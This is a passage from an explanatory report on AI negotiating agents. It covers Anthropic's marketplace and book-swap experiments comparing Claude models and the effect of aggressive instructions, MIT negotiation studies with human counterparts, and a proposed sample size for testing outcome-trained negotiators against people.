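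Anthropic ran three other markets at the same time for comparison. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median item sold for $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, the same seller and buyer traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

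Some people asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After accounting for those prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the selling price, and buyers who gave them did not pay significantly less. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one bargained throughout as a sorrowful cowboy because its owner had asked it to.

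The evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but people chose their own instructions. With 69 participants, a modest benefit from aggressive instructions could also have gone undetected.

The participants' opinions were a poor measure of performance. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A company that judged its negotiator by customer satisfaction could easily miss that customers were getting worse prices.

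A second experiment tested instructions more directly. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude about their tastes in a short chat and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. Some agents were told to be ruthless, and others also had to help everyone leave with a book. The instruction to be ruthless raised an agent's score by 0.02, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12.

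According to Clubic, that score was based on Claude's ranking of the books rather than the person's own. Anthropic separately asked participants to rank ten books and found that the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An agent could therefore trade skillfully for a book its owner didn't want, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what agents didn't know about their owners. Simulators avoid this problem by giving the model its owner's exact preferences, so a high score in a simulator does not show that the agent would serve a real person well.

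The agents in the MIT competition and both Anthropic experiments relied on prompts and were not trained on the results of their negotiations. Opus's advantage over Haiku is evidence that the underlying model matters, but not that outcome rewards produce a better negotiator.

### People as counterparts

In both Anthropic experiments, people owned the goods but models did all the bargaining. The MIT project also let people negotiate with the agents. When Vaccaro and colleagues published their preprint, 259 people had completed 1,550 such negotiations. The researchers were still collecting data because they estimated that ranking the agents reliably would take at least 100 negotiations with people per agent. People's and models' ratings of the negotiating experience had a correlation of 0.54, so models' ratings can give a rough idea of how people will feel about an agent but can't replace people's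 own ratings.

The Deal or No Deal experiments of 2017, 2023 and 2024 tested negotiators trained on outcomes against people, but they used small networks or GPT-3.5. More recent experiments by Bergemann et al., Liu et al., Wang et al., Miceli-Barone et al., and Tabacof and Joglekar tested trained negotiators only against other models. People might walk away from the low opening offers and repeated demands that the opposing models tolerated, as they did in 2017.

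A direct test need not be very large. Researchers could randomly assign people to negotiate for real money with either the trained or the untrained version of the same model. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 290 people per version to detect a drop in the deal rate from 80% to 70%. That is 580 negotiations, well under the number the MIT project had already collected. Inviting the same people back for a second negotiation would also show whether the agent's tactics still work on someone who has seen them before.
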